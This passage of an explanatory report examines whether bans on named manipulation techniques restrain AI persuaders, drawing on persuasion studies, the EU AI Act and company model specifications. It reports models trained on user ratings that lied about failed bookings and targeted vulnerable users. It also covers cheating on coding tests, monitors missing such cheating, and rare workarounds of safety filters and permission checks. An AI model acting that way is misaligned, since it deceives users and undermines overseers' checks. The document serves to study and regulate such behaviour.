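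The prompts told the models throughout to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article. Training still made false claims more common in most cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description never mentioned the material. The instruction was barely enforced, since the training rewarded whatever the audience preferred and did not penalize false claims. El and Zou never ran the experiment without the instruction, so their results cannot show how much it helped. Without it, the models might have misled customers far more often.

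OpenAI's service rejected the researchers' job to train GPT-4o-mini on election content but accepted their jobs on sales and social media, which used the same training method. Because the ban applied to a listed subject, it stopped the method only in politics.

The simulated audience affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The gains in sales seem to depend less on the simulation, since human participants chose the trained Llama's pitches 56% of the time.

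GPT-4o's checks were also narrow, amounting to short lists of cues. It counted any number absent from the source as disinformation, so it would flag a true statistic from elsewhere and miss a false claim without a number. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back". El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 100 messages and found good agreement on most harms, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that people labeled as encouraging unsafe acts.

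### Models trained on user approval

An older experiment gives the clearest example of one manipulative technique replacing another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

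To stop this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. The model then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying about bookings, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The model's starting point and goal were the same in both versions, so the filtering is a convincing explanation for the change in technique.

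The reviewing model had a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour in one version and a set of written principles in another. Neither was a list that forbade lying and permitted discouragement, but the model recognized a plain lie more readily than a discouraging remark, so the general rule worked in practice like a list of the behaviours it could spot. Williams and colleagues also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do, which turned the filter into a penalty. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

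In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. When only 2% of users were likely to reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hide nearly all of this. Mixing in conversations from standard safety training, up to three quarters of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

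Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they concede that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. In one setting, users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience and rated the chatbot accordingly. The experiment shows that training can lead a chatbot to these techniques when ratings reward them, but it doesn't show how often real users' ratings would reward them.

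Their filter removed conversations from training, so the model could adapt to it. Filtering finished outputs does not by itself teach the model anything, but it can block only what the filter detects. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on single functions but only 42% to 65% on software projects. Penalizing visible signs of misbehaviour can also teach a model to conceal it. Gomez cites Baker and colleagues (2025) on this risk.

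### When restraint reached beyond the named behaviour

Some measures reduced cheating overall, not just one technique. Zhong and colleagues let models end an impossible task by flagging it for a human. On the software projects, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. When Gomez combined the policy document with a tool for reporting faulty tests, cheating fell to 5.3%, and six of the eight models did not cheat at all. Of the 154 reports that models filed, with or without the policy, 153 identified the actual fault.

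The tool's description also told models that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the wording may account for some of the effect. A similar reporting option would be harder to offer a commercial persuader. A programming assistant can satisfy its user by reporting a broken test, but a system scored only on sales gains nothing by reporting that it cannot sell honestly.

Gomez's count also depends on judging models by their methods. In 70 of the roughly 193 cheating runs across the four main conditions, the model edited a test file but still submitted a correct solution. Under a rule based on outcomes, these runs might not count as cheating.

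Changes in training can also have wide effects. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models trained on arithmetic puzzles with an extra line in the prompt that invited them to exploit a loophole. They exploited it almost every time during training, but almost never after the line was removed. Inviting the behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of banning it, seems to have tied it to that line. It is unclear whether this would work for a large model with many loopholes.

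*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight larger models on twenty programming tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in early ones. The improvement may be limited to some kinds of task, since Prasad and colleagues judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated in 76% of its data-analysis runs. Their judges were AI models, but a third judge, from a company whose models were not in the study, found a similar overall rate of cheating.

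Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models did. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, it worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, to finish a user's task. Anthropic also tested how well a version without safeguards could run an influence campaign. That version scored within the range the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated.

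## Do the listed techniques explain how AI persuades people?

Researchers can test whether a list of banned techniques targets the wrong ones by giving an AI model the same goal with and without instructions to use those techniques, then measuring how far people's opinions move. Several teams have done this with human rather than simulated participants.

### Eight manipulative cues

In the Google DeepMind study of March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants in the policy experiments considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Those in the finance experiments divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and those in the health experiments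 chose between two invented supplements.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model instructed to pursue a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal, using specific manipulative cues. The second group's model had the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to a model.

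The team chose eight cues after consulting academics in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity, "othering and maligning" (blaming or vilifying an out-group), making people doubt sources around them, such as the news media, and making them doubt their own perception or memory. A countdown clock that restarts would count as false urgency.

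An AI judge then looked for the cues in every response from the policy experiments. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of responses from the other model. These rates measure propensity, which is how often a persuader uses manipulative cues, while efficacy is how often it changes what people believe or do. If the cues caused most of the persuasion, the model told to use them should have had much higher efficacy.

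The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the extreme. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two AI groups.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
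| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
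| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy experiments, more than tripling the rate of cues made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes, but this does not prove that the cues had no effect. With about 500 people in each group, the 3-point gap in switching sides is compatible with a true difference of almost 10 points, or with a small one in the opposite direction. The group whose model used more cues also scored at least as high on all twelve outcomes, which would be surprising if the instruction made no difference. The extra cues probably helped a little, but most of the effect on policy opinions did not depend on them.

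The second model also used some cues, so the experiment tests something closer to a partly effective ban than a perfect one. A covert goal alone seems to be enough to produce some cues. In separate conversations with simulated participants, 22.3% of responses contained a cue when the model had a covert goal and no instruction to use cues, compared with 1.9% when its task was to help the participant decide.

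### The exceptions in finance and health

The health results are the study's best evidence that cues can matter. The model told to use them persuaded 55% of its opponents to switch supplements, 14 points more than the model without that instruction, which was also worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. A ban that removed the cues might therefore have had a real effect in health, and perhaps a smaller one in finance.

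However, Akbulut and colleagues had checked their AI judge only on policy conversations, so they did not measure how often either model used the cues in health or finance. The instructions may also have changed more than the use of cues. Participants in the health experiments rated the model told to manipulate as more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and more helpful (3.2 against 2.7). The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information it had received, which made the conversation dull. Telling it to use cues may have made it less rigid. And because only the other model was told not to invent anything, some of the gap could come from fabricated claims rather than from guilt or fear.

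The researchers also found that appeals to fear and guilt, two of the three most common cues, correlated negatively with changes in belief and behaviour. Othering and casting doubt on the participant's sources correlated positively with changes in belief. This is weak evidence for dropping fear and guilt from a list of banned techniques, because the analysis was exploratory. The team did not correct for the number of correlations it tested, and it revised the results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data. A model may also use fear or guilt because the participant is already resisting, in which case the cue would result from the failure to persuade rather than cause it. To settle this, researchers would have to assign single cues at random.

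It is also hard to tell when a model is using these cues. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. Experts labelled some of the difficult examples, and on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with laypeople. An enforcer can see a countdown clock restart, but people can disagree about whether a remark about crime exaggerates a real danger.

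### Hidden goals without named tactics

A smaller experiment gave a similar result with different tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as making an unnecessary purchase or blaming oneself for a quarrel. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

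In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the agent had only a hidden goal and 41.5% when it was also given the tactics, compared with 12.8% for the helpful agent. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative agents. For the helpful agent, the paper reports 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the main text, both far below 60%.

The agent with the tactics rarely chose the notorious ones. In financial conversations, 3.0% of its responses used urgency and 2.4% used guilt, while 29.8% stressed how pleasant the choice would be. Using tactics also made people more suspicious. In these conversations, 28.9% of the people who met this agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who met the agent with only a hidden goal. A persuader who wants to avoid suspicion may therefore drop some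 listed tactics before anyone bans them, just as an online shop may prefer mild dark patterns to aggressive ones.

In finance, the tactics led to larger changes in how people rated the options, though in the emotional scenarios the changes were smaller. The rates of harmful choices were similar, but with so few participants, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

A list of tactics may be more useful for warning people than for restraining the persuader. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics in the model's replies and revealed its hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface. Because the interface revealed both tactics and incentives,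 the experiment can't separate their effects. If hidden goals cause most of the harm even without special tactics, as Sabour and colleagues found, then knowing the incentive may have protected people more than knowing the tactic's name.

### Persuasion by volume of facts

The number of factual claims an AI makes is the most consistent predictor of how far it changes political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found this in their 2025 *Science* study, which also included their reward model. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models, and the researchers randomly varied the model's prompt to compare persuasion strategies.

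A prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Some strategies that are better established in psychology did worse than the basic prompt. They included moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences through sympathetic questions. Tailoring the argument with information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

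The team then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that had received their developers' own training.

A team led by Hause Lin reached a similar conclusion in *Nature* the same year. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris model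 moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.51. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

Lin's team classified 27 strategies that the models used, and supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. AIhub reports that a model became far less persuasive when the team prevented it from using facts. This was in effect a ban on one technique, and the model found no equally good replacement. That counts against the strong claim that a persuader can always make up the loss, although a model following a prompt for three rounds does not search for alternatives as thoroughly as a firm that runs thousands of tests. The technique with the weakest substitutes was also one that no legislature would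 want to ban, since it consists of giving people information.

Prompts can change many things at once, so the link between claims and persuasion might still have been a coincidence. A follow-up experiment tested the link by limiting how much the AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The strongest humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

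The researchers then coached the debaters and restricted one version of the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, like a debater's. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The restricted AI lost roughly 30% of its effect and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also enjoyed the restricted conversations less and felt less understood, so the drop in claims may not explain the whole loss. But their ratings fell most for how strong the arguments were and how much they felt they had learned.

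Emphatic language does not explain the AI's advantage either, because the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders. The DeepMind list of cues includes nothing like writing 300-word replies or sending them instantly. A regulator who searched those conversations for guilt, fear and false deadlines would not find what made the AI more persuasive.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

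### Accuracy and persuasion

Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% accurate. The more persuasive setups tended to be less accurate. When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

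The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people, so a ban on false claims would probably not reduce persuasion much. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model pushed to make many claims probably just makes more mistakes.

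The comparison with debaters supported the same conclusion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants thought it had lied or made things up.

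The effect of banning false claims would therefore depend on how many true ones the persuader could use instead. An advocate of a well-supported policy could drop every falsehood and lose little, but an advocate with little evidence would soon run out of things to say, so the ban would still be worth having. However, it would be hard to enforce through instructions alone. Lin's team told its models to stay factual, and they still made false claims, more of them on behalf of right-leaning candidates, according to Vargiu and Nai.

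### Changing minds and prompting action

Facts are less important when the persuader wants people to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 17,950 responses in total, in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

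The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and moving them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. Other strategies used emotion or the prospect of regret. A prompt that let the model combine all of these strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. Across the eight strategies, how much a strategy changed attitudes did not correlate significantly with how many signatures it produced.

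This limits how much the account based on facts can explain, and it gives emotional techniques a larger role than the opinion studies do. But a short list of bans still looks unpromising, because a persuader barred from using the planning technique could switch to escalating commitments and keep about 97% of the effect. The strategies were evenly matched, as in the version of the toy model where bans achieve least. For attitudes, the best strategy had more than ten times the effect of the worst, so banning the best one could achieve a lot, but unfortunately that strategy is again giving people information.

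The DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues measured actions as well as beliefs, and the instruction to use cues did not significantly change what people did in any of the three subject areas. This is compatible with the petition study's findings, because the eight strategies in that study were mostly not on the DeepMind list. Some techniques may prompt action effectively without being the ones that experts regard as the greatest threats to deliberation.

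### True stories that mislead

Even a perfectly enforced ban on falsehood would allow people to mislead with true statements. The best measurement of this problem comes from social media, not chatbots. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how 13,206 links affected Americans' willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. They ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine content changed their intentions, then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of the links they had not tested.

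*Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report by the American infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, gives view counts for vaccine-related links from January to March 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the total. Unflagged stories that implied vaccines were harmful received hundreds of millions of views. One *Chicago Tribune* article, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Its headline was true, but readers could easily take it to mean that the vaccine was likely to kill them.

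Each view of a flagged link lowered the intention to get vaccinated more than a view of an unflagged sceptical story did. But after weighting by views, Allen and colleagues estimated that unflagged sceptical stories lowered it by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged links.

These are predictions about intentions, not counts of people who refused a vaccine. If flagging a link reduced how many people saw it, part of the gap exists because flagging worked. But the flags could not have prevented most of the estimated harm, because they covered only false content. They were mistargeted rather than evaded, since nothing suggests that newspapers wrote the true stories to get past fact-checkers. Still, anyone who wanted to discourage vaccination could have learned from these numbers that sharing a true story was safer and more effective than inventing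 one about microchips.

An AI persuader can select facts that support one side, and it can do so thousands of times a day. A fact-checker who examined its claims one by one would pass each of them.

### Effective persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion can work by giving people good reasons, so even if the listed cues explain little of AI's influence on opinions, the techniques that do persuade people don't necessarily belong on the lists. People who change their minds about a railway after hearing 37 relevant facts may have reasoned well. Whether a one-sided selection of accurate facts is manipulative is disputed.

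Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. Under the first two explanations, the AI could be persuading people through their own reasoning, provided that its claims were true. The third looks more like manipulation, because people would be responding to the length of the list rather than its content. The AI's fast replies may add to this effect, since participants had less opportunity to think of objections than they did with a human.

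An experiment could test the third explanation by giving some people many weak arguments and others the same number of strong ones. If both groups changed their opinions equally, they probably weren't weighing what they read. Until someone runs it, a rule against sheer volume would risk banning the conversations in which people learn the most, along with those that only overwhelm them.

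## How do AI laws and company policies define forbidden manipulation?

Legislators and AI companies have had to write rules against manipulation before anyone has settled whether overwhelming someone with accurate facts is manipulative. The most far-reaching law is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI. Its ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

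The ban in *Article 5* combines a method-based rule with an outcome-based one. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which work without people being conscious of them, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone significant harm.

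Under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, an enforcer must show both a forbidden kind of technique and a harmful result, actual or likely. By contrast, Britain's list of 32 practices is based only on the method, and California's definition of a dark pattern only on the effect.

### The Commission's worked examples

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025. Authoritative interpretation is reserved for the EU's Court of Justice, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

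The guidelines illustrate subliminal techniques with images that flash past too quickly to notice consciously. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that such images can still influence attitudes or behaviour. Manipulative techniques include messages tailored to someone's personal data to exploit a weakness, and deceptive ones include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the examples generally assume the ban's other conditions are met, so a technique isn't illegal just because it appears among them.

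Two hypothetical chatbots in the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* show that the ban depends heavily on harm. One uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Its users may suffer some discomfort and stress, but the Commission does not consider that significant harm, so the chatbot is lawful even though its method is the first on the Act's list. The other, a wellbeing chatbot, exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow its advice and suffer serious harm, the ban applies even if the company did not intend the harm.

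The ban covers the second example even though the Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, because it includes techniques with either a distorting objective or a distorting effect. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a February 2026 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. The Commission adds that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that happens to reward them. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned from such feedback to talk people out of their trips. Nobody had asked it to, so a ban that depended on intention would have missed it.

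The Commission also tries to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's freedom to decide. Such persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Article 5(1)(a) bans "manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques as broad categories rather than listing specific ones, so a company can't escape the ban just by inventing a new tactic. It could probably get around the ban more easily by keeping the harm to each person small. A persuader that costs each of a million people €20 may have distorted a million decisions without significantly harming anyone. The Act mentions harm to a "group of persons", and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but it is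 unclear how a court would add up many small losses.

### Criticism of the word "subliminal"

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was much closer to a list. It banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of a few vulnerable groups, but did not define "subliminal". In the strict psychological sense, the word refers to stimuli that people cannot consciously perceive, which excludes nearly everything in the previous sections. For example, people can see a countdown clock and read every fact a chatbot gives them.

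In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) drew on cognitive psychology to argue that the proposed ban should also cover other mechanisms from behavioural science, including gradual changes to what people want. For example, a recommender system could slowly steer someone towards content that is easier to predict or sell. They also thought that almost anyone could be vulnerable, since a system can exploit differences in personality as well as age or disability. They wanted harm to include the loss of time and autonomy.

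*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Nyrup and colleagues, 2023) proposes a broader definition, under which a technique can be subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions and beliefs. This would cover many visible techniques. It might also cover the long, factual replies that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, if the number of claims moved readers without their realizing it. A definition this broad needs another condition, which in the Act is harm, to keep ordinary persuasion legal.

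The European Parliament addressed part of this criticism by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the final text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Much less now depends on the meaning of "subliminal", but the change did less to address harm. The Commission's guidelines discuss physical, psychological and financial harm, so a person who has wasted hundreds of hours on an app would have to show that the lost time amounted to one of these.

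### Rules for customers

AI companies publish their own rules. Usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model, and model specifications describe how the model should behave. Safety frameworks commit the company to testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when it finds them.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies combine a general principle with a list of banned uses. Customers may not use its services to "manipulate or deceive people" or to "exploit people's vulnerabilities". The list includes scams, impersonation and political campaigning. The ban on political campaigning covers a subject rather than a technique, so it also bans honest campaign material. The general principle applies without the proof of harm that the AI Act requires, but the policies do not define manipulation.

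Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 relies more on lists. It prohibits fraud, predatory practices, misinformation and various kinds of interference in elections, with examples under each heading. It also requires businesses to tell customers when they are talking to an AI. This keeps customers from mistaking the AI for a person, but an AI that discloses what it is can still manipulate them.

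### Rules for the model

One of the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) is that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". The *Model Spec* also forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", or to pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In one example, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the right answer is that the free plan may be enough.

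These restrictions apply mainly to what OpenAI or the model might want. OpenAI gives more freedom to developers, its term for businesses that build products on the model. In another example, a shop has told the model not to mention other stores unprompted, and to steer customers to the shop's own products if they ask about competitors. The Spec treats an answer that follows these instructions as correct. OpenAI says it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That may hold for restrictions users can notice, but a shopper who never learns of a cheaper product elsewhere has no reason to leave.

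On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, which Constantin (2026) lists in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That describes nearly the opposite of manipulation but names no techniques. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

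In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Spec with an older version and thought them similar in substance, with unchanged red lines. One small addition is that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. The AI in Arbital's heroin story planned to do this by having a machine, and then hired humans, do what its programmers had forbidden. The new rule covers this common form of circumvention, but a model still has to recognize when it is doing it.

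Anthropic goes further in relying on judgment. It published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list. *Claude’s Constitution* explains that judgment can adapt to new situations, while rules can do damage when a model follows them rigidly in cases where they don't serve their purpose. But Anthropic concedes that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It prefers clear rules where mistakes would be very serious, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

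The constitution treats manipulation as a matter of honesty. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's reason. The constitution also forbids "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings". This would rule out the notice in the opening example, in which a shop with a full warehouse tells customers that ten people are viewing an item.

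Businesses can restrict what Claude talks about, but they can't have it manipulate users against the users' interests, for example through "false urgency, exploiting emotions, or threats". These techniques only illustrate the principle, so a technique isn't acceptable just because it isn't listed.

### The disclosure test

The constitution also has a test that applies even to techniques nobody has described. If Claude is influencing someone in a way that it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong. Claude has to imagine explaining to the person what it is doing and why, and treat any reluctance to do so as a warning. It does not have to announce every choice of words.

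For the viewer notice, the explanation would be something like "We're showing you this to make you hurry, although we have plenty of stock." No shop would want to display that, and the notice would stop working if it did. A salesman who truthfully mentions that a coat is waterproof loses nothing by adding that he hopes this will persuade the customer to buy it. The test separates the two cases without naming any technique, so a persuader who switches to a new one has to pass it again.

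There is some evidence that disclosure weakens manipulation in practice. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, a model lost most of its influence once people could see its tactics and hidden incentives. But some techniques still work after people know about them. For example, a user may stay hooked on an app after reading how its designers made it addictive.

The test can also fail because it depends on what the persuader would be comfortable with, and a model that has learned to regard pressure as ordinary salesmanship may feel no reluctance. Asking how the customer would react to the explanation is stricter, and OpenAI's new Spec comes close to this. Mowshowitz quotes its instruction to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information" while leaving the decision to the user. The model must still predict the reaction correctly, and a model under pressure to make sales has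 a reason to predict a favourable one.

People may also have innocent reasons for not wanting to disclose something. A seller won't reveal the lowest price it would accept, and a friend may not want to explain that she is choosing her words carefully because someone is upset. Anthropic's wording allows for this, since it treats discomfort with disclosing as a sign that something has likely gone wrong, not as proof.

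### Thresholds for dangerous persuaders

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on whether to treat manipulation as a severe risk that needs testing before release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped counting mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and said it would deal with them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

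That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if its manipulative capabilities could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm. This is mainly an outcome threshold, because it names no techniques and depends on how much the model could change people's beliefs and behaviors and how much harm would follow. Since it covers what a model could do, reaching it is a reason to add safeguards and does not count as a breach.

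Akbulut and colleagues' results support that choice. Manipulative cues did not reliably predict influence, so a threshold based on the number of cues could have passed a model that strongly influenced people while flagging one that had little effect.

### Who looks for breaches

| Text | Whom it binds | Kind of rule | Who looks for breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Method and outcome together | National authorities |
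| OpenAI's usage policies | Customers | Principle with a list | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Customers | Mostly a list | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | Principles with examples | OpenAI and outside researchers |
| Claude's constitution | The model | Principle with a few examples | Anthropic and outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google | Outcome threshold | Google |

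A developer who breaks a usage policy may leave evidence in the instructions they give the model, and OpenAI uses automated monitoring to find possible violations. It is much harder for users to detect a violation. OpenAI notes that they may not know the developer's instructions exist, and that their goals may differ from the developer's. For example, a shopper can see that a chatbot is friendly, but not that a developer told it to be friendly to people who live alone.

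When a model breaks the rules it was trained to follow, its training has failed, and such failures are found by testing the model. Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented OpenAI's own tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Outsiders can test the models too, because the specifications are public. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the companies' published rules and found differences in compliance of up to 20%. It also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec already prohibited. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. These documents restrain a model only to the extent that training works, however well they describe manipulation.

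### One sales conversation under every text

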